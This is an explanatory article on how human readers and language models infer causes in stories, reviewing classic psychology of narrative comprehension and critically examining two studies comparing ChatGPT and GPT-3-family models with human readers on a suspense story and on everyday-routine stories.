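# Causal reasoning about stories in language models and human readers

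## How readers infer causes and consequences in stories

Causal reasoning about stories means working out why events happened and what is likely to follow from them. Writers leave many of these connections for the reader to infer. Someone who reads that a boy touched a hot stove and then ran to the tap connects the two events without needing a "because". Psychologists have studied such inferences since the 1970s. In the last few years, researchers have also tested language models on stories. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Most experiments comparing them with people used models from 2022 to 2025 and take many of their terms and methods from the research on human readers.

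### Antecedents, consequences and situation models

A causal antecedent is an earlier event or state that explains an event in the story. A causal consequence is an event or state that a story event causes, or that a reader expects it to cause. Wei and Knoeferle (2023), in *Causal inference*, give the example "John jumped from the window". A reader may suppose that the room was on fire (an antecedent) and that John hurt himself (a consequence).

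*Constructing inferences during narrative text comprehension* (Graesser, Singer and Trabasso, 1994) classifies the inferences readers can make from a story. Its categories include causal antecedents, causal consequences, superordinate goals (the larger aim that an action serves), subordinate goals (the steps toward that aim) and states, such as the look of a room. The paper mainly claims that readers make some of these inferences under most conditions and skip others. On this theory, readers keep asking why things happen, so they infer antecedents and superordinate goals as they read, because these answer that question. According to a summary in a set of Vanderbilt University course slides, *Comments on Graesser, Singer, and Trabasso* (2019), readers mostly don't infer consequences, subordinate goals or states, because these don't explain anything that has already happened.

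Readers build a situation model, a mental representation of the people, places, times, goals and causes in the story. In *Discourse Comprehension*, Graesser, Millis and Zwaan (1997) distinguish this level of representation from the surface code, which is the exact wording, and the textbase, which holds the ideas that the sentences express. Memory errors provide evidence for a separate level. In a 1972 experiment discussed by Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), people were less likely to confuse two sentences that described different situations. They seem to have stored the situation and worked back from it to the sentence. Zwaan and Radvansky add that many researchers equate understanding a text with building a coherent situation model.

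Readers build a situation model partly from scripts, which are knowledge of the usual sequence of events in routine activities such as baking a cake or eating in a restaurant. A diner who is paying the bill has presumably eaten, so the writer doesn't need to mention it. Scripts let readers make inferences with little effort, but they also make inference hard to study, because a reader who knows the script can give the right answer without attending to the particular story.

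### Tests for a causal link

To compare readers' inferences with the structure of a story, researchers first need a way to decide which events cause which. Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek supplied one in the 1980s. Cevasco and van den Broek (2019), in *Contributions of Causality Processing Models to the Study of Discourse Comprehension*, trace its three criteria to philosophical and legal theories of causation:

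- Priority: the cause never comes after the effect.
- Operativity: the cause is still in force when the effect occurs.
- Necessity: had the cause not happened, the effect would not have happened either.

The necessity test applies "in the circumstances" of the story. A dropped match may be necessary for the fire in this barn on this night, even though other fires can start without one. Van den Broek, Linzie and colleagues (2000), in *The role of causal discourse structure in narrative writing*, add a sufficiency test, which an event meets if a second event is likely to follow from it in the circumstances. A causal link is strongest when the cause is both necessary and sufficient.

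Cevasco and van den Broek list four kinds of causal link: physical causation, psychological causation (an event produces a feeling or thought), motivation (a goal produces an attempt to reach it) and enablement (the cause is necessary but not sufficient). Burris and Brown (2014), in *When all children comprehend*, give simple examples of the first two: a jar falls off a windowsill and shatters, and a boy becomes angry because a frog gets away.

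Here is an invented story of six events.

1. A storm blew down the fence around Marta's field.
2. Her goat walked out onto the road.
3. Marta wanted the goat back before dark.
4. She went next door and borrowed a bicycle.
5. She noticed that her neighbour had painted his door green.
6. She caught up with the goat at the bridge as the light was going.

Seven pairs of events pass all three tests.

| Link | Kind | If the first event had not happened | Also sufficient? |
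|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | enablement | the goat stays in the field | no, a goat may ignore a gap |
| 2 → 3 | psychological | Marta has nothing to want back | yes |
| 2 → 6 | enablement | there is no goat at the bridge | no |
| 3 → 4 | motivation | she has no reason to borrow a bicycle | no, she could have walked |
| 3 → 6 | motivation | she does not go after the goat | no, the goat might outrun her |
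| 4 → 5 | enablement | she is not standing at the door | no, she might not look |
| 4 → 6 | enablement | on foot, she arrives too late | no |

A causal graph shows events as points, with arrows from causes to effects. In this story's graph, the main chain runs from the storm to the goat on the road, to Marta's wish, to the bicycle, to the bridge. The goat's escape and Marta's wish also have arrows directly to the bridge. The green door has an arrow from the bicycle but none leading out of it. Researchers call such an event a dead end.

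The first link passes the operativity test because the gap in the fence is still there when the goat moves, even though the storm is over. If someone had mended the fence overnight and the goat had then jumped the gate, the storm would still have come first but would no longer have been in effect.

Some of these verdicts need judgement. For example, the story doesn't include enough detail to settle whether Marta could have reached the bridge on foot before dark. A judge who thinks she could would delete the arrow from 4 to 6, which would take the bicycle off the main chain. Judges still agree fairly well. In experiments by van den Broek and colleagues, agreement between two judges was 91% on whether a link existed and 90% on whether it rested on necessity, sufficiency or both. The necessity test also has a known weakness with backup causes. If Marta had left the gate open as well, the goat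 would have got out anyway, so the test would reject the fence as a cause even if the goat had walked over it.

Ordinary readers seem to share this notion of cause. Cevasco and van den Broek describe a 1989 study in which college students rated how strongly pairs of story statements were connected. Ratings were high when a pair met all the criteria, lower when it failed one, and lowest when the supposed cause came too late. Students also saw a relation between events connected only through a series of intermediate links, as the storm and Marta's wish are here.

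### What causal graphs predict

A causal graph predicts that people should remember events on the main chain better than dead ends, and events with many links better than events with few. In the story above, the storm and the green door have one link each, so they differ only in whether they are on the main chain. People should remember the goat's escape, which has three links, better than either.

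Studies going back to 1980 support both predictions, and the same two properties go with higher ratings of importance and more frequent inclusion in summaries. Cevasco and van den Broek report a 1982 study in which the same event was easier to recall in a story where it belonged to the chain than in one where it was a dead end, which suggests that chain events are not remembered better simply because they are more striking in themselves. Even four-year-olds remember highly connected statements more often than poorly connected ones.

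In *Causal Reasoning in the Comprehension of Simple Narrative Texts*, Fletcher and Bloom (1988) had 48 undergraduates read short stories and later write down all they could recall. Whether a statement lay on the causal chain accounted, on its own, for 24% of the variation in recall, and its number of causal links, on its own, for 22%. These two measures overlap heavily. Combined with a count of shared references (how often statements mention the same person or thing), they accounted for 27%, but shared references added nothing beyond the causal measures.

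Fletcher and Bloom then asked what a reader with a small short-term memory keeps in mind from one sentence to the next. They compared several strategies by how well each predicted recall. The strategy that predicted recall best was to keep in mind the latest event on the chain that has a cause but no consequence yet. After the second sentence of Marta's story, that event would be the goat on the road. A model of recall based on this strategy explained 31% of the variation, compared with 21% for a model that selects statements by topic and recency and 18% for one that selects them at random. Causal structure seems to affect what readers attend to while reading as well as what they recall afterwards, though more than two thirds of the variation in recall remains unexplained.

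Causal links also shape what people write when asked to continue a story. Van den Broek and colleagues stopped 30 students at 16 points in a short narrative and asked each time what happened next. Of the 480 continuations, 414 had a causal link to the last sentence, and 409 of those were consequences of it. For only seven of these consequences was the last sentence sufficient but not necessary. People avoid such continuations because they are too predictable to tell the reader anything new, as when "Jimmy walked through the doorway" is followed by "Jimmy was now outside the room." Because the question invites consequences, the result shows what people can produce on request but is weak evidence of what they predict silently as they read.

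### How much readers infer without being asked

Researchers have disputed which inferences readers make automatically since 1992, when Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed the minimalist hypothesis. *Minimal or Global Inference during Reading* (1994), a reply by Singer, Graesser and Trabasso, describes the hypothesis as limiting automatic inferences to two kinds, those based on quickly available information and those that help make neighbouring sentences coherent. Graesser, Singer and Trabasso's own theory holds that readers search for meaning and try to explain events across the whole text as well as from one sentence to the next.

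Suppose a story mentions Marta's wish, and three pages of village gossip follow before she borrows a bicycle. A minimalist expects the reader to connect the two events only if the wish comes to mind easily or the sentence about the bicycle makes no sense without it. Under the rival constructionist theory, the reader looks for her reason even if neither condition holds.

Experiments support both sides. In *Superordinate Goal Inferences*, a study of how readers respond to characters' actions, readers saw sentences at a rapid fixed pace and were tested after only 250 milliseconds. Good comprehenders had already inferred the larger goal behind the action, which is hard to explain by a slow search. By contrast, the eye-movement study *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading* (2021) found no compelling evidence that children infer across a whole text as they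 read. The children linked a new sentence to earlier information when the link was easy (rain and an umbrella) or when something clashed (rain and a sunhat). These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the first comes from skilled adults and the second from children who are still learning to read well.

*Minimalism versus constructionism*, a reply to McKoon and Ratcliff, argues that the choice is a false one, because even connecting two neighbouring sentences often depends on the kind of constructive process that minimalists want to do without. This seems right. Cevasco and van den Broek describe an experiment in which students read that Dorothy poured water on the fire and that the fire went out. Afterwards they were quicker to answer whether water extinguishes fire than students whose sentences did not call for that knowledge. The inference is local, since the two sentences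 are adjacent, but it draws on a fact about the world that appears in neither of them. Later theories mostly drop the opposition. *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers* describes one of them, the RI-Val theory, in which three processes start at different moments and then run in parallel: memories related to the text become active, the reader combines them with the text, and the reader checks the result.

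Both camps expect readers to infer few consequences in ordinary reading. They make exceptions for cases where the text leaves almost no room for doubt, such as an actress falling from a fourteenth-floor window, or where an expected consequence would repair a gap in the story. They also agree that readers do not make even a local inference if they lack the fact it needs. In comparisons with language models, a question after a story measures what a person can infer when asked, which may include inferences the person did not make while reading.

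### Quick inference and deliberate analysis

Brain imaging suggests that people rely on partly different brain systems to infer causes in a text and to solve logic problems. *Neural Correlates of Causal Inferences in Discourse Understanding and Logical Problem-Solving* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) pooled 19 imaging experiments on inference in connected text and 20 on logical problems, such as syllogisms and "if–then" arguments. Inference in text mainly engaged frontal and temporal areas on the left side of the brain, while logical problems engaged a separate system in the frontal and parietal cortex.

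In *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (Hauptman and Bedny, 2025), twenty adults in a scanner read pairs of sentences, for example that Hugh sat by sneezing passengers on the subway and that he now has COVID. Their task was to spot occasional "magical" pairs, such as one in which a woman ends up with a cucumber for a nose, and they were not asked about causes. Neither the brain's language network nor its logic network responded more to causal pairs than to unconnected ones, and the language network responded more to the unconnected pairs. Inferences about illness instead engaged an area that responds to people and animals, and inferences about broken objects engaged an area that responds to places. Earlier studies often failed to match their causal and non-causal texts for difficulty, which may explain some of the disagreement in findings. Because the readers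 only had to recognise causes they already knew about, the paper leaves open whether a deliberate search for an unknown cause, such as a doctor's diagnosis, uses general reasoning systems.

### How researchers measure people and models

The simplest evidence of what readers infer is what they say caused an event, how strongly they rate a link between events, and what they recall. To detect inferences during reading, psychologists record how long a reader spends on a sentence, where the eyes go, or how fast the reader can say a related word aloud. *Attentional Competition and Semantic Integration in Low- and High-Span Readers* explains that someone who has inferred that a vase broke says the word "broke" more quickly.

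Slow reading can mean that a reader is building a causal connection or that the reader cannot find one. Wei and Knoeferle cite experiments in which a close causal connection sped up reading. People read "The next day his body was covered with bruises" fastest after a sentence about Joey's brother punching him again and again, slower after one about Joey falling off his bike, and slowest after one about him going to a neighbour's house to play. But Cevasco and van den Broek report a 1990 study in which people slowed down at sentences with causal links to earlier ones, and the researchers took the extra time as a sign that readers were making the inference. Experiments on everyday routines address this ambiguity by keeping the target sentence the same and changing only what comes before it.

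Language models also give answers, and researchers can put the same questions to them as to people. The nearest equivalent of a reading time is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a word in its context:

$$S(w_t) = -\log_2 P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the word in question and $w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}$ are the words before it. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2, and a higher value means a less expected word. If a model gives "bruises" a probability of 1/8 after the story of the punches and 1/1,024 after the story of the visit to play, the surprisals are 3 bits and 10 bits. The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words. Rare words have high surprisal whatever the plot, so it is more informative to compare the same word's surprisal in two contexts. Even then, the difference shows only an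 association, since a model may have learned that punches and bruises often occur together in text. That falls well short of Trabasso and van den Broek's necessity test, which requires judging what would have happened without the punches.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a story. The information might be whether Marta's fence is up or down at a given point. Researchers then test the probe on stories it wasn't trained on. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model also uses it to answer questions, researchers have to alter the activations and see if the answers change. Probes require access to a model's internals and surprisal requires access to its word probabilities, so for many commercial models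 the answers are the only evidence available.

Those answers can depend on whether the model writes anything first. Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and a user can often get it by asking the model to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought before answering, with no special request. Every word the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, so the final answer depends on the chain as well as on the story. For Marta's goat, a useful chain might go through the events in order and state whether she would have reached the bridge without each one. The brain-imaging results concern people, so they don't support equating a written chain with deliberate human analysis or an immediate answer with quick inference. A chain can also leave out whatever led the model to its answer. Only experiments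 can show whether writing one improves answers about stories.

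## Chinese pupils and ChatGPT answer questions about a suspense story

In *Complementary Advantages of ChatGPTs and Human Readers in Reasoning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave Chinese pupils and two versions of ChatGPT a suspense story without its ending, and asked why various things in it happened. The pupils did better on most of the questions. The researchers conclude that human readers are better at causal inference, which is a broad claim to make from one story and five questions.

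The pupils were about 17 and attended a school with middling English results. They had studied English for at least six years and knew roughly 4,150 words. They had 15 minutes to complete the answer sheet for this story, and 82 of the 114 pupils in the study gave valid ones. The chatbots were ChatGPT, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, which ran on GPT-4. Neither was a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues had each chatbot fill in the answer sheet 82 times to match the number of pupils.

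The study also tested common sense and the ability to name a character's emotions. The common-sense test had 28 questions. The pupils scored 87% on the 13 about famous Chinese people and the customs of the city of Fuzhou, compared with 67% for GPT-4 and 62% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 93% on the 15 about daily life, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for the pupils. The published example of a daily-life question asks whether a one-year-old began to sing, cry, say or talk, which tests English vocabulary as much as common sense. In the emotion test, the pupils and chatbots read 24 very short stories and supplied a word for what the main character felt. GPT-4 did best on positive emotions and the pupils on negative ones.

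### The story and the questions

Zhou and colleagues adapted their story from a reading exercise for learners of English. The full text is in the University of Victoria's *The Death Car*, with a note that it comes from a common urban legend. The story goes like this up to the missing ending.

On a cold, rainy night, George and Marie Winston are driving along empty country roads to a party. A news bulletin interrupts the music on the radio to report that John Downey, who murdered six people before police caught him two years ago, has escaped from a mental hospital. He is large and very strong, and listeners are told to call the police if they see anyone acting strangely. Soon afterwards the engine dies, and George steers the car off the road and under a large tree. Before he leaves to find a house with a telephone, he tells Marie to lock the doors, hide under a blanket in the back, and open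 up only if she hears three knocks.

Soon she hears scratching that seems to come from the roof, then three slow knocks there. The knocking goes on all night, and George doesn't return. At sunrise, three police cars race up and stop around her. An officer takes Marie by the hand, tells her she is safe, and asks her to walk to the police car without looking back.

Zhou and colleagues added one detail to the radio bulletin: Downey killed his victims by hanging them. A Chinese translation followed the word "hanging", because they glossed words the pupils hadn't learned. They asked five questions:

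1. What might the scratching noise be?
2. Why didn't George come back?
3. Why did the police surround the car?
4. What might have caused the bumping? (A) the murderer, (B) the branches, (C) the raindrops, (D) George's legs.
5. Why did the police tell Marie not to look back? (A) She might see George's body hanging from the tree. (B) She might see the murderer behind the car. (C) The branches had scratched the car badly. (D) Looking back is bad for someone who has just woken up.

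### What the pupils and the chatbots answered

In the original ending, Marie turns round and sees George hanging from the tree, his body swinging in the wind and his feet bumping on the roof. The right answers to the two multiple-choice questions are therefore D and A. According to the key, the answers to the open questions are that the killer was strangling George against the car roof (question 1), that George was dead (question 2), and that someone may have seen the body and called the police (question 3).

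The table lists the most common answers to the open questions and how many times each occurred. For the multiple-choice questions, it gives the share of correct answers.

| Question | Pupils | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scratching | George's body or his struggling (70), the murderer (7) | the murderer (65), branches (16) | the murderer trying to get in (78), branches (23) |
| 2. George's absence | he was dead (82) | he met the murderer (44), got lost (24), came to harm (21) | the murderer harmed or killed him (36), he met the murderer (29), became a victim (15) |
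| 3. Police | George was dead (56), someone found his body (18) | a report or tip about the murderer (82) | a search for the murderer (74), George's body or disappearance (34) |
| 4. Bumping | 81.7% | 2.44% | 0% |
| 5. Warning not to look back | 96.34% | 29.27% | 100% |

The pupils and the models differed most on what caused the bumping. Sixty-seven of the 82 pupils chose George's legs, while GPT-3.5 gave that answer in two runs and GPT-4 in none. No single sentence of the story gives the answer, so a reader has to connect the hangings in the radio bulletin, the tree, George's failure to return and the officer's warning, which comes only after the noise. Zhou and colleagues think the pupils connected events across the whole story, while the models failed because they based their answers on what came before the noise, such as the escaped murderer and the tree, and did not revise them in light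 of later events.

GPT-4's last two answers are hard to reconcile. In all 82 runs it accepted that Marie might see George's body hanging from the tree, but it never concluded that his legs were hitting the roof below. One possible reason is that a model writes its answers in order, so GPT-4 would have answered the question about the bumping before it reached the one about the warning. Another is that the last question is easy to answer by elimination. Scratched paintwork and the dangers of looking back after a sleep are implausible explanations, so the murderer behind the car is the only serious alternative to the right answer.

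The correct option in question 5 also gives away most of the other answers, since it mentions George, his death, the hanging and the tree. A pupil with the whole sheet could read ahead and then go back to the question about the noises. Zhou and colleagues don't report whether the models received all five questions at once. If they didn't, the pupils had a large hint on question 4 that the models lacked. Even if the models saw them all, only the pupils could change an earlier answer after working out a later one.

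The open questions are harder to score. The original ending explains the bumping but not the scratching, so the key to question 1 is Zhou and colleagues' own reading. For that reading to be right, the killer would have to catch George, who has gone to look for a house, and quickly bring him back, and Marie would have to hear only scratching while a man was strangled just above her. Branches are at least as good a guess. The key also puts the killer on the roof, which makes "the murderer" partly right, although most of GPT-4's answers had him trying to get into the car.

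The answer key for question 3 begins with "maybe". The bulletin asks people to call the police about anyone suspicious, so a tip about Downey could have brought them. But the police drive straight to the car and already know that Marie shouldn't look behind her, which suggests that someone had told them about the body. Judged strictly against the key, the pupils did poorly here too. Only 18 mentioned anyone finding the body, while 56 wrote just that George was dead. GPT-4 mentioned the body or George's disappearance 34 times, but Zhou and colleagues count those two answers together, so we don't know how many match the key.

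Some of the totals also exceed the number of answer sheets. GPT-4's answers add up to 105 for the scratching and at least 108 for the police, GPT-3.5's to 89 for George's absence, and the pupils' to 83 for the scratching. Zhou and colleagues may have counted an answer twice when it named two causes. Readers can't work out from these figures what share of the answers to an open question was right, so only questions 4 and 5 have usable scores.

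### The follow-up prompt

After seeing these results, Zhou and colleagues sent both chatbots a further prompt with four steps:

1. Outline the plot: opening, build-up, climax and follow-up.
2. Pick out the key details that may affect the ending.
3. Decide from these which characters the story centres on.
4. Revise your answers on the basis of this analysis.

GPT-4 now chose George's legs as the cause of the bumping. It attributed the scratching to George's body or "the murderer's interaction", and wrote that the police had been searching for the murderer and had found the crime scene. GPT-3.5 still attributed both noises to the branches. It also answered that Marie might see the murderer standing behind the car.

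Only GPT-4's answer about the bumping clearly goes from wrong to right, though Zhou and colleagues say that the model corrected its answers to all five questions. They had already accepted its explanation of George's absence, and it had already been right about the warning in every run. Its new answer about the scratching leaves two causes open, and the one about the police doesn't mention anyone reporting a body. Zhou and colleagues present the new answers as examples and don't count how many runs produced them.

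The prompt changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the chain of thought requested in its first three steps caused the improvement. GPT-4 also got a second attempt, and its earlier answer to question 5, which described George's body hanging from the tree, was probably part of its context. If so, it could have used that answer to explain the bumping, without any outline of the plot. Zhou and colleagues sent the prompt only after they knew GPT-4 had made mistakes, and the instruction to revise may have given this away.

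In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five language models to answer questions and then review their answers. One test asked which of four lines of reasoning best explained a given answer to a mathematics problem. After review, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while that of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, fell from 80.1% to 78.7%. In a separate condition, the researchers told the models when an answer was wrong. GPT-4o then corrected 33.4% of its errors, almost the same as the 33.3% expected from dropping the first answer and guessing among the other three.

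Question 4 also has four options. If GPT-4 had taken "revise" to mean "wrong" and guessed again among the other three, it would have chosen George's legs in about 27 of 82 runs. One example of a corrected answer isn't enough to tell such guessing from real insight into the plot, but a count of corrected answers could have been. The wording of the prompt can matter too. In a test where models rated film reviews, Tao and colleagues' usual prompt asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier rating. When they asked it to revise only if it found a specific error, it changed its ratings much less often.

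Some evidence, however, suggests that the outline helped. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models asked to correct themselves on multiple-choice questions change few answers and rarely recover from a wrong first choice, so a bare request to reconsider would probably not have changed GPT-4's answer about the bumping. GPT-3.5 was also told to revise and kept the branches as its answer, so the instruction alone doesn't force a change.

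A simple control would have been to run some copies of the prompt with only the fourth step, and others with the first three steps before any answer. It would also have needed to count the correct answers that the model replaced. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a second pass with no new evidence can spoil a right answer as well as correct a wrong one. The pupils never got a second attempt, so there is no human baseline for GPT-4's revised answers.

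### Do people reason better about the story?

The 82 runs of GPT-4 all come from the same trained network, so treating them as separate participants, like 82 pupils, makes the sample look larger than it is. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, lists this among the common statistical errors. The runs varied little in the emotion test. For a story about boredom, ChatGPT gave only two different words in 82 runs. Across all the stories, the pupils gave about 25 different words per story and each chatbot about seven.

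GPT-4 scored zero on the question about the bumping. If the runs were independent draws, its true rate of correct answers to this question would very probably be below 5%. We can't infer from this how often it would miss a hidden cause in other stories, because *The Death Car* was the only story tested. The pupils' score can represent similar pupils, but also only on this story. Estimating how people and models compare on stories in general would require many more stories.

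The pupils are also an unusual human baseline. They were reading a foreign language, and fluent adults might do better. On the other hand, the Chinese gloss picked out the most useful word in the story. Zhou and colleagues also left out 32 pupils whose sheets had missing answers, and weaker readers may have been more likely to leave blanks. But the gap on the question about the bumping is too wide for this to explain, since 59% of the pupils would still have been right if all 32 had answered wrongly.

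The story was a poor choice for a test of reasoning because it is so well known. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, versions of the legend, "The Boyfriend's Death", commonly include a parked couple, a mysterious scratching or tapping, a rescue at daybreak and a hanged or beheaded boyfriend. The warning not to look back is in every version. Both models' training data almost certainly included the legend, so GPT-4 could have answered question 5 from stored knowledge. Recall can't be the full explanation, however, since a model that fully remembered the legend would also have identified what was bumping on the roof. Some pupils may have known the legend too, but Zhou and colleagues don't report asking them.

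They also conclude that GPT-4 is better at inferring consequences than antecedents. Their questions can't show this, because the two they label as consequences are both "why" questions. George's death explains an absence already reported in the story, and the body in the tree explains a warning the officer has already given, so both are antecedents in the classification by Graesser, Singer and Trabasso that the study draws on. A question about consequences would be what Marie will do next, or what will happen if she looks back. GPT-4's scores of 0% and 100% are therefore for two questions about causes, one of which has much weaker distractors.

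The chatbots' one clear failure was in explaining the bumping. It has a definite answer, which the original ending confirms, and most of the pupils found it from clues spread across the story. The two chatbots almost never did, at least on their first attempt. Part of the gap may come from the hint in question 5. Branches are also a reasonable answer for anyone treating the story as a report of real events, though they don't explain why the noise began only after George had left. The pupils may have had the advantage of knowing that a suspense writer who mentions hangings, a tree and a noise on the roof usually means the reader to connect them. Using that knowledge is part of understanding a story, but it differs from working out causes by logic, which is how Zhou and colleagues describe the pupils' success.

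No one seems to have published a rerun on newer models, so these results describe chatbots from 2023. Repeating the test unchanged would now prove little, because the questions and answer key have been online since then and may be in later models' training data. A more useful rerun would alter the plot, for example by having George come back at dawn with a mechanic and find a broken branch swinging against the roof. A model that still answered "George's legs" would be relying on the legend rather than the altered story.

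## Everyday routines in which a cause is stated, denied or left out

For *Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference*, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2024) wrote 21 stories about everyday routines. They made three versions of each by changing one event, so that a cause was stated, denied or left out. Readers can't know in advance whether a woman baking a cake has decorations for it, whereas they may already know how an urban legend ends. The researchers timed 251 people reading the stories and measured surprisal in 35 language models released between 2018 and 2023. People slowed down when a story contradicted itself, and surprisal rose in most of the larger models. When a story left the cause out, people read at about their normal speed, but the models' surprisal rose roughly as much as it did for a contradiction.

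### Anne's cake

In the cake story, Anne is having a party and decides to bake. She chooses a recipe and sets out the ingredients, and then the versions differ:

- Stated: she gathers her utensils and gets out the cake decorations.
- Denied: she gathers her utensils and realises that she has no cake decorations.
- Omitted: she gathers her utensils and turns on the oven. The story doesn't mention decorations.

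The versions are almost identical after this. Anne mixes the batter, bakes the cake, lets it cool and covers it with vanilla frosting. The key sentence comes next: "Then, she added star-shaped sprinkles and cleaned up the kitchen."

In a baking story, getting out the decorations makes it possible to add sprinkles. The two events in a story are about 74 words apart on average, and no other event directly causes the second. If the baking story leaves out the decorations, readers therefore have only their script for baking as a reason to expect sprinkles. In the versions that deny the cause, one character forgets her sunscreen, and another buys only drinks because nobody is hungry, so there should be no popcorn later.

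### How people read the three versions

Each person read three stories, on different topics and in different versions. The text appeared one passage at a time, and Hong and colleagues recorded how long people spent on the passage with the dependent event (in Anne's story, the sentence about the sprinkles). They dropped one story because of a typo, along with some extreme reading times. This left 704 readings, about a dozen for each version of each story.

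People took about 23% longer to read this passage when the story had denied the cause than when it had stated it, and about 19% longer than when it had left the cause out. They were only 4% slower when the cause was left out than when it was stated, a difference well within the margin of error. The experiment shows that omitting the cause disrupts reading less than denying it. It doesn't show that the omitted and stated versions are equally easy to read, because the true effect of omission could be anything from a 6% speed-up to a 15% slowdown.

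Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that people easily fill in the missing event from their knowledge of the script. The ratings they collected after each story make the picture less simple. People rated how sure they were that each event had happened, from 0 (not at all) to 7 (very). These are the averages across all the stories:

| Version | Enabling event (getting out decorations) | Dependent event (adding sprinkles) |
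|---|---|---|
| Stated | 6.41 | 6.13 |
| Omitted | 4.85 | 4.91 |
| Denied | 3.67 | 3.79 |

If everyone had assumed that Anne got out some decorations, the rating for the omitted version should have been close to 6.41. People were also less sure about the sprinkles, even though every version mentions them. Hong and colleagues suggest that people pay little attention to an event that fits the script easily, so they remember it less well when asked about it later.

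Another possibility is that many readers never inferred the missing event. Sprinkles on a cake are normal, and a reader can accept them without thinking about where they came from. The minimalist hypothesis predicts this, since the sentence makes sense without the inference. The spread of the ratings suggests that readers differed. For the enabling event in the omitted version, the standard deviation was 2.89, while answers spread evenly over the whole scale would have given 2.29, so many answers must have been near one end or the other.

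The ratings for the denied version were even more divided. Some readers may have decided that Anne hadn't really added sprinkles, and others that she must have found some decorations after all. Hong and colleagues propose both strategies but didn't ask readers to explain their ratings.

### GPT-3 and the sprinkles

The main comparison used 20 models that predict each word from the words before it, as a person reading the story has to. They ranged from the first GPT, with 148 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with 175 billion. None was a reasoning model. The comparison left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities they gave to words in a supplied text. For each version of a story, Hong and colleagues averaged the surprisal of the words that describe the dependent event, such as "added star-shaped sprinkles".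 These words are the same in all three versions.

In the preprint of the paper, Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues (2023) give GPT-3's figures for Anne's cake:

| Version | Probability of "added" | Surprisal of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.09 | 20.31 |
| Omitted | 0.02 | 27.94 |
| Denied | 0.01 | 27.98 |

Compared with the version that states Anne has decorations, surprisal is 7.63 higher when the story leaves them out and 7.67 higher when it denies that she has any. The increases are almost the same even though the version that leaves them out contains no contradiction, so the increase after the denial doesn't by itself show that GPT-3 detected one.

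The preprint labels these figures averages, but they fit better as totals for the phrase. Most of the surprisal comes from "star", whose probability rounds to zero in every version. Once GPT-3 had that word, it gave "shaped" and "sprinkles" probabilities close to 1, so they add almost nothing. Nobody could have guessed the shape of the sprinkles, so the total is weak evidence about causal reasoning, and only the differences between versions matter. If the figures are totals in bits, GPT-3 gave the phrase a probability about 200 times lower when the story omitted the decorations than when it stated them, and only about 3% lower than that when the story denied them.

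### Which models registered the contradiction

Across all the stories, eight of the 20 models had reliably higher surprisal after a denied cause than after a stated one. All eight were among the ten models with at least 6.7 billion parameters; the other ten models had fewer than 2 billion. The two large models that did not show this reliable difference were both versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

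Hong and colleagues also tested 15 masked models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides of it. Four showed the difference, but none of those four showed it on a second, larger set of stories.

The researchers then compared the omitted version with the other two for the eight models that had passed. The table gives their statistical estimates as percentages, showing how much higher surprisal was, or how much longer people took, than in the stated version.

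| Readers or model | Denied | Omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers (reading time) | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 | 80% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-3, davinci-002 | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-3, davinci | 23% | 43% |
| InstructGPT, davinci-instruct-beta | 23% | 48% |
| Vicuna-13B | 25% | 45% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-3, curie | 26% | 58% |

The percentages for reading time and surprisal can't be compared in size, but the order of the three versions can. People's reading times were close whether the cause was omitted or stated. Every model's surprisal was reliably higher when the cause was omitted than when it was stated, and no model's surprisal was reliably lower when the cause was omitted than when it was denied. In curie, the smallest model, surprisal was reliably higher after an omitted cause than after a denied one.

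It makes sense to raise the probability of sprinkles once Anne has got the decorations out, because many people bake cakes without sprinkles. It is harder to defend giving sprinkles about the same probability when the story doesn't mention decorations as when it says that Anne has none.

The small number of stories affects some of these results more than others. Testing 20 models produces some reliable-looking differences by chance, and Hong and colleagues didn't correct for this. They say that with a correction most of the models would no longer show a reliable effect of contradiction, and name text-davinci-003 as the exception. According to their table, davinci-002 should also remain significant, because its p-value is below 0.001 and a simple correction for 20 tests sets the threshold at 0.0025. The difference between stated and omitted causes is more reliable, with p-values below 0.001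 in seven of the eight models. The similarity between omitted and denied causes is less certain, because a test on about 20 stories could miss a moderate difference. For text-davinci-003, surprisal was in fact slightly higher when the cause was denied than when it was omitted, which is the correct direction.

### Does mentioning decorations make sprinkles more likely?

Hong and colleagues suggest that mentioning decorations lowers surprisal in the denied version, because "she didn't have any cake decorations" contains words related to sprinkles and the omitted version has none. The contradiction would raise surprisal, and if the two effects were about equal, the two versions would have similar surprisal, as with GPT-3's 27.94 and 27.98.

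GPT-3's figures for the separate words fit this account. "Added" is less likely in the denied version than in the omitted one, but the total hardly changes, so "star" must be slightly more likely. The denial made GPT-3 less likely to predict that Anne would add anything, but more likely to predict a decoration if she did. These figures come from only one story, and the published probabilities are rounded.

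The stated and denied versions both contain the word "decorations", so mentioning it can't explain the difference between them. The larger models must in some way distinguish having decorations from lacking them.

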